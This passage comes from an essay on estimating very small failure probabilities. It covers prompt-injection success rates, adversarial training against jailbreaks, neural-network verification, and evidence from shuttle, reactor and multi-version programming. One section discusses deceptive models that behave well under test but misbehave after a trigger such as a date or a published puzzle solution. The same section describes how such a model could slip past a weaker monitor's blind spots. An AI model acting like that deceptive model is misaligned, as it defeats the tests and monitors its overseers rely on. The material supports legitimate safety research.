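For hostile shares of 1 in 1,000 or more, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values came from limited samples and were uncertain by about 28%, so the comparison shows agreement only within that uncertainty. Both the estimates and the reference values used the formula η × hostile rate, so the comparison could not reveal an error in it. Wang and colleagues describe the formula as a scaling rule, not a model of how users behave.

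The correction also depends on the input distribution. When the style of attack changed, the old correction gave an error of about 42%. Refitting it on labelled examples of the new style reduced the error to 2.9%, but a service would have no such examples of an attack that was new to it.

Both η and the hostile rate can also change quickly. If a working attack spreads online, the hostile share might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and the success rate from 10% to 90%. The overall failure rate would then be 90 times as high.

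### What a search, a proof and an estimate establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search | That a failing input exists, with an example | How often failures occur, and what another search would find |
| Proof | That no input in a stated region breaks a stated rule | Inputs outside the region, and harms the rule omits |
| Estimate | Roughly how often failures occur under a stated input distribution | Which inputs fail, and what happens after a large shift |

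A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center, 2024), Mark Xu suggests treating the searchers as an input distribution and asking how likely they are to find a failure. If a team makes 10,000 independent attempts without success, then by the 3/n rule its chance of success per attempt is below 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Another team with different ideas draws from a different distribution, and there may be no useful C relating the two distributions.

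*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers regularly miss failures before release. It cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies.

### Training on the failures that a search finds

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail, then train the model on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used this method to try to make failures extremely rare. A language model wrote the next sentence of a story, and a classifier was meant to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier failed to recognise, sometimes with a tool that suggested wording changes. The team then retrained the classifier on these examples.

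Afterwards, the average time to find a failure had roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Someone with the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences both before and after training. But the test was too small to detect even a halving of the miss rate. To have a good chance of detecting that, the test would have needed about 50 misses before training, which would have taken roughly 2.5 million labelled sentences instead of 100,000.

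Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the training had not created these failures. The contractors' examples became milder, but the researchers could still construct blatant ones with different tactics.

*Antares-Smaug* (2026) separates attacks that resemble the training examples from attacks that do not. The paper describes a model trained on four families of attack and also tested on families it had not seen.

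| Attacks | Success without the training | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the training families | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| Unseen but similar families | 33.4% | 3.4% |
| Unseen and dissimilar families | 25.4% | 20.2% |

An attacker who switched to the dissimilar families would still succeed one time in five. In another version trained on a single family, attacks from one unseen family succeeded 6.2 percentage points more often than without the training. That suggests training can occasionally make other failures more common, although it is one result among many comparisons.

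*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small language model. Training on attacks from an automated search made those attacks less successful but gave no more protection against unfamiliar strategies, and a fresh search again succeeded 40% of the time. The training examples clustered around a few strategies. On this evidence, adversarial training removes the failures a search finds and similar ones, but most other failures remain and can be found by searching again.

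Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that models remain vulnerable after adversarial training because the training examples cover only a little of what people might write. Standard methods look for the worst small variation on each example, so a model can refuse an elaborate attack and still answer a simple rewording of the same request. Their remedy is to have another model write varied prompts that would plausibly lead to a given harmful answer, then train on the worst variations of those. They report much better resistance than earlier methods.

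They also prove a bound on how much the model's average loss can differ between generated and real prompts. If the two distributions differ by ε in total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event), the average losses differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and ε is 1%, the limit is 2 percentage points. That is informative when attacks succeed 20% of the time, but it is 20 million times a failure probability of 1 in a billion. The C-fold bound remains useful for rare failures because it shrinks along with the original probability.

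### A proof about one image

A yearly competition tests programs that prove properties of neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines each task as a network, a rule for a stated range of inputs, and a time limit. In one set of tasks, the network sorts small colour images into ten classes. The program has 100 seconds to prove that changing each colour value by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, never changes the class. An image has 3,072 such values, and each can go up, go down or stay the same, so the proof must cover up to 3³⁰⁷² images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶.

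The winning program, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on the network's outputs over the whole region at once. For example, if a score equals 3 + a − b, and a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the score is always at least 1, so the program doesn't need to try particular values. When the limits are too loose to settle the question, the program splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part.

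A successful proof holds for any input distribution within the region, so an attacker who stays inside it cannot succeed. But the proof covers only one network and the region around one image. The two networks in these tasks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so a proof about one image gives little assurance about another. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel usually changes many pixel values by more than 1/255, which puts the new image outside the region.

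These networks have about 70,000 parameters, and the largest in the competition has 138 million, far fewer than current language models. Ladner and colleagues also note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so a real machine can give a different result for cases very close to the boundary.

Proofs are more practical when a system has few inputs and engineers can keep them within the range that the proof covers. Another network in the competition, for aircraft collision detection, has only five inputs, and a simple program could reject any values outside that range. A language model's inputs are harder to confine, since two wordings of one question can give the network completely different inputs. The rule that defines a bad output is also harder to write. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model to classify outputs, for example by whether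 it finds a bug in some code. A proof would then establish how that model would classify the outputs, even where the classification is wrong.

### A model that waits for deployment

Some researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for signs that it is being tested and behaves well whenever it finds them. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests would find no failures, and a search for failures might not produce an input that convinces the model it is 2032.

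Wu and Hilton, and Xu in more detail, propose estimating the failure probability on a broad distribution that gives some probability to every input the model might receive in deployment. The C-fold bound shows why even a tiny failure probability on this distribution would matter. Suppose that one part in a million of it consists of realistic deployment inputs in their natural proportions. C is then at most 1 million, so a failure probability below 1 in a trillion on the broad distribution means a failure probability below 1 in a million in deployment. Showing that by naive sampling would take 3 trillion failure-free tests, so Wu, Hilton and Xu want methods that can estimate a failure probability without finding a failure.

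Xu argues that even a rough estimate could be useful, because the failure probabilities of a deceptive model and a harmless one should differ enormously. A deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for real use and act. A harmless model should almost never produce a catastrophic plan by accident, since such a plan needs many specific parts.

In Xu's illustration, an output is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once. If the feature behind each is active 1 time in 100, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 are active is 1 in 10⁴⁰. But if a single decision by a deceptive model activates them all, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100. An estimate that assumed independence would therefore miss deceptive models, which it was meant to detect.

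False alarms could also ruin the comparison, as they do with automated judges of harmful answers. If the program that detects catastrophes wrongly flags 1 output in a billion, those errors would hide a deceptive model's real catastrophe rate of 1 in a trillion. Wu and Hilton therefore call for a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model could meet it by accident. Nobody has yet written such a definition, and it would exclude many serious harms.

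Xu's default plan is for a weaker, trusted model to examine the stronger model's outputs. If the trusted model recognised only one catastrophe in a million, the risk estimate would be a million times too low but still above zero. But if it could never recognise certain catastrophes, a deceptive stronger model that knew which ones could pass as harmless. Xu still expects defining catastrophe to be easier than finding a good estimation method.

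A distribution can also be too broad to be useful. Random text gives every possible input some probability, but almost all of it is nonsense, so C is enormous. A deceptive model could wait to misbehave until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, which it expects someone to publish. If the solution is a particular 256-bit number, the estimate would have to be reliable for probabilities of about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Xu accepts that testers would miss such a model unless the estimate included all the information the model had about its future inputs.

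The calculation itself may be infeasible. Accurately estimating such probabilities for arbitrary programs is at least NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. Xu hopes to avoid this by using the information that training used to produce the model. The Alignment Research Center's later article *Competing with sampling* accepts that such methods can at best match sampling in the general case, so any advantage would have to come from the structure of particular networks.

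## How can a calculated failure probability be wrong by orders of magnitude?

Every method described so far gives a correct probability only if the reasoning behind it is correct. An analyst may overlook a cause of failure, treat linked failures as independent or make an arithmetic error. When the calculated probability is tiny, the chance of such a mistake is usually much larger than that probability and can account for most of the real risk. Decades of experience with the Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors suggest that some official failure probabilities were too low by a factor of hundreds or more.

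### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report on a catastrophic risk gives the probability of the catastrophe on the condition that the report's own argument is sound. A decision-maker needs the probability without that condition. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound,

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

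Suppose a calculation puts a risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million, to the total risk. The case where it is sound adds just under 1 in a billion. The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure.

If the catastrophe then happened, there would be a 99% chance that the argument had been flawed. Refining the calculation from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion would lower the total risk by only 1%, while a check that halved the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total. Possible flaws limit how low the estimate can go, much as a judge's false alarms limit how low a measured failure rate can go in tests of language models.

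Ord and colleagues sort the flaws in a risk estimate into flaws of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate because nobody in his day knew about radioactive heating, so he estimated the Earth's age at only 20 to 40 million years. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, had an adequate theory but left the decay of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft through a calculation error, when one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

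One estimate is that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The true rate of serious flaws may be higher because many flawed papers are never retracted, but physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers.

One example is a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Physicists had put the chance of producing a kind of matter that could consume the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but observers on any planet would find that their own planet had survived, however dangerous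 the universe was. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

### Are the other two numbers just guesses?

The 1 in 1,000 and the 1 in 10,000 are guesses, so the total is a guess too. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give the risk if an argument is flawed. Accepting the figure of 1 in a billion also requires a guess about that risk. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the total stays under twice the calculated figure only if the risk given a flaw is below 1 in a million, and that claim needs its own evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the loss of the shuttle Challenger, adds that rough probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself a choice.

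This reply is enough to reject an estimate of 1 in a billion, but it does not establish 1 in 10 million. If the risk given a flaw could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 10, the total risk could be anything from 2 in a billion to 1 in 10,000.

A mistake could also have made the calculated risk too high. For a figure near 50%, that is as likely as making it too low. For a figure of 1 in a billion, a mistake is more likely to have made the risk too low, because almost every other possible probability is higher.

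Critics also worry that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They accept that some tiny probabilities are reliable, such as the odds in a lottery. Unlike a reactor or a language model, a lottery is a simple system designed to give known odds.

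A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the risk from flaws. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the second term in the example falls from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 billion. Physicists took this approach for the Large Hadron Collider, arguing that any black holes it made would decay at once, and separately that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

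*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰, and argues that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than the estimate itself. Even if each argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, it would take ten independent arguments to bring the chance that all were flawed down to 1 in 10⁴⁰. Arguments from people with the same training and textbooks are unlikely to be that independent.

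### Failures with a shared cause

A calculated failure probability can be far too low if it assumes that backup systems fail independently. Suppose a plant has two safety channels, each of which fails on 1 demand in 10,000. If they fail independently, both fail on 1 demand in 100 million. But if 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a design mistake, both fail on about 5 demands in a million, which is about 500 times as often.

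Engineers call this common-cause failure. Adding a third channel would cut the independent figure to 1 in a trillion, but the system would still fail on 5 demands in a million if the shared cause disabled the third channel too. Even if only 1 failure in 10,000 had a shared cause, the chance of both channels failing in the two-channel system would double. By the 3/n rule, showing that the share is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 recorded failures, none of them with a shared cause.

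Bad conditions can link failures even if no single event disables both channels. Suppose extreme heat accompanies 1 demand in 1,000, and each channel fails only in that heat, 1 time in 10. Each channel still fails on 1 demand in 10,000 overall. If the channels fail independently of each other in the heat, both fail 1 time in 100 then, or on 1 demand in 100,000 overall. That is a thousand times what an engineer would calculate by multiplying the two channels' average failure rates.

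Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, discusses the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the probability of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. In 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Separately written programs that vote on an answer can also fail together. Knight and Leveson showed this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random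 tests before it entered the experiment.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. At least four programs failed together on 361 inputs, although the chance of this happening even once would have been less than 1% if failures were independent.

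About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its results. In another case, two programs mishandled points on a straight line. One failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which the other failed.

Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that single programs failed on 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, while groups of three failed on 4 in 100,000, which is about 17 times better. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on about 1 input in a million, which is more than 600 times better.

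In the reply, Knight and Leveson answered Algirdas Avižienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students, who promoted the method. The UCLA team blamed the result on casual classroom programming, a small task and weak testing, and said that their own experiment with six programs had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team had not tested for independence, and that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. They also argued that the UCLA specification described the design in so much detail that the programmers had little room to differ.

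Their best evidence was a later NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs and a development method close to the one at UCLA. Its programs did not fail independently either, though groups of three failed about 30 times less often than single programs. Both experiments used students and small programs, so neither shows how much voting among professionally written versions would improve the reliability of a large system. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and that engineers should not assume it elsewhere without evidence.

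Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that interest in the method has revived because language models make extra versions easy to produce. Versions from the same model may share more mistakes than versions written by students who had never met, so researchers would need to measure again how often they fail together.

### When dependence matters little

Dependence matters much less for a system that fails if any one of its parts fails. Suppose each of two parts fails 1 time in 10,000. The system fails almost 2 times in 10,000 if the parts are independent, and 1 time in 10,000 if they always fail together. An engineer who wrongly assumes independence therefore overestimates the risk by less than a factor of two.

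Park, Kim and Haftka, in *Ignoring Dependence between Failure Modes is Reasonable for Low Probabilities of Failure*, calculated the error from treating a structure's two possible failures as independent. The error in the failure probability was less than 10% when the margins against the two failures followed normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8 and the probability was below 1.4 in 10,000. The error could reach 70% when extreme values tended to occur together, but this was still smaller than the error from estimating the material's strength from a limited number of tests.

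Dependence between backup channels matters less when they fail often. If each of two channels fails 1 time in 10 and 5% of those failures have a shared cause, both fail about 1.4% of the time, compared with 1% under independence. Assuming independence causes an error of orders of magnitude only when engineers multiply small probabilities to get a much smaller one.

### Two losses in 135 shuttle flights

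The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among NASA's managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

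The shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two were lost, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The observed loss rate was 1 in 68 flights, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million. If the chance of loss had been 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 39%.

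The engineers gave Feynman their estimates after Challenger was lost, so the 110 later flights are a fairer test of those estimates. At the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, those flights would have included 1.1 losses on average, and there was one. At the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of any loss would have been about 0.1%. One loss can't confirm the engineers' figure precisely, but it is strong evidence against the managers'.

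The managers' figure did not come from the record of earlier rockets. A range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a manned vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

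### How many reactors have melted?

Nuclear engineers do calculate their figures. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the results. Raju collected figures for three newer designs. Core damage was supposed to occur 7 times in 10 million reactor-years for the French EPR, 5 times for the American AP1000 and once for a Russian design. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.)

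By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had operated for 15,247 reactor-years. At the core-damage rate calculated for the EPR, they would have had about 0.01 core-damage accidents. The actual number depends on how such accidents are counted.

| What the count includes | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors, including early experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
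| Commercial reactors with significant melting | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, each as one | 3 | about 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Only reactors with Fukushima's types of containment | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and Raju counts them separately because all three contribute to the total reactor-years. This is correct for estimating the average rate of damaged reactors, which doesn't require the meltdowns to be independent. But a single tsunami caused all three, so they provide much less evidence about the rate than three unrelated accidents would.

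The record rules out the EPR's rate for past reactors, however the accidents are counted. At that rate, even three separate accidents would have had a probability of only about 1 in 5 million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a less ambitious target, which is for calculated core damage to occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Whether the record also rules out that rate depends on the count. At exactly once in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of six or more accidents would have been about 0.5%, but the chance of three or more would have been 20%.

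The Nuclear Regulatory Commission objects to all such comparisons because they treat every reactor as identical, although calculated rates for American plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten. Operators have also made major improvements after accidents and risk assessments. Raju allowed for safety that improves exponentially over time and still found the low figures virtually impossible to reconcile with the record. In his simplest model, the probability that the true rate is 1 in 10 million or lower is 4 in 10²⁴. By the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, that number shouldn't be taken literally either, because his model is far more likely than that to be wrong.

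The record contains almost no data on the newer designs, so their figures can't be tested directly against it, but an older claim can be tested more fairly. Raju cites a 1966 assessment in which General Electric gave its reactors a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure per year, because each of three major subsystems was expected to fail only once in a hundred years. General Electric designed the Fukushima reactors. If its claim had been right, the chance of at least one such event in the 1,900 reactor-years in the table would have been about 0.2%. Choosing that group of reactors after the accident makes the contrast look somewhat stronger than it is.

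The error probably comes less from data on components than from missing accident sequences. The NRC reports that measured failure rates of individual components generally agree with the rates in its assessments. But a sequence that analysts omit adds nothing to the calculated total, like a failure region that a simulation never samples. Analysts developed detailed models of fires only after a serious one at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. A French study around 1990 found that core damage could be about as likely during shutdown or low-power operation, which earlier studies had largely ignored, as at full power.

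Omissions matter most for the most expensive accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared calculated damage with the losses from 99 nuclear events. The calculated distribution had a thin tail, while the real losses followed a power law. Events that cost more than $1 billion were about a hundred times as frequent as calculated.

### What practitioners do about it, and what it costs

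One response is to report a range instead of a single figure. In an NRC example, the assessor is 90% sure that a plant's core-damage rate lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per year. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the median is 1 in 100,000 and the mean is 2.7 in 100,000. If the range were ten times wider at each end, the median would stay the same but the mean would rise to about 50 in 100,000.

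A range is harder to act on than a single number. When the NRC wrote its rules, its staff considered testing both the mean and a high percentile, but chose the mean because it is simple to compare with a limit. The mean depends heavily on the upper end of the range, where there is the least evidence. The range covers only the uncertainties that the assessor thought of.

A safety margin can reduce risk even when the exact failure probability is unknown. If the cables in the first section were 20% stronger on average, with the same spread, their failure probability would fall from 2 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10 million. The owner would have to pay for roughly 20% more steel and support its weight. The benefit would be smaller if the tails were heavier than those of a normal distribution, and the extra steel would not help if the cable's anchor gave way.

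People can also mistake partial damage for evidence of a safety margin. On an earlier shuttle flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests had shown that the seal failed only when cut as deep as its full radius, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seal to erode at all. He argued that if the expected load cracks a new bridge's beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor because the design has already failed.

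Analysts can also overestimate each uncertain quantity on purpose. The overestimates multiply, so if ten factors are each twice too high, the result is about 1,000 times too high. Uneven overestimates can also misdirect spending. If analysts overestimate the risk from floods by a factor of 2 but the risk from fires by a factor of 20, the owner may buy fire doors when a sea wall would prevent more accidents. The NRC therefore asks for realistic calculations and leaves caution to the people who make the decision. It allows pessimistic assumptions in a first pass, and analysts then refine them for the sequences that turn out to matter. Ord and colleagues add that pessimistic inputs don't protect against a wrong theory or a missing cause.

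Operators can also monitor near-failures, which are common enough to count. Two channels that each fail on 1 demand in 10,000 should produce about 20 single failures in 100,000 demands. If operators record 60, or find that two of them happened together, they know the calculation is wrong long before an accident. Converting near-failures into an accident rate is harder, because someone has to estimate how many would have become accidents, and the count omits failures that give no warning.

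Monitoring also takes discipline, because a near-failure that ends well can look like proof of safety. NASA kept flying with eroded seals partly because earlier flights with eroded seals had succeeded. It responded similarly to cracks in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines. Aviation regulators count a cracked blade as a failure, but some at NASA proposed to count only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. Taking near-failures seriously means stopping to investigate a system that has always worked so far, and accepting the delay even when the investigation finds nothing dangerous.
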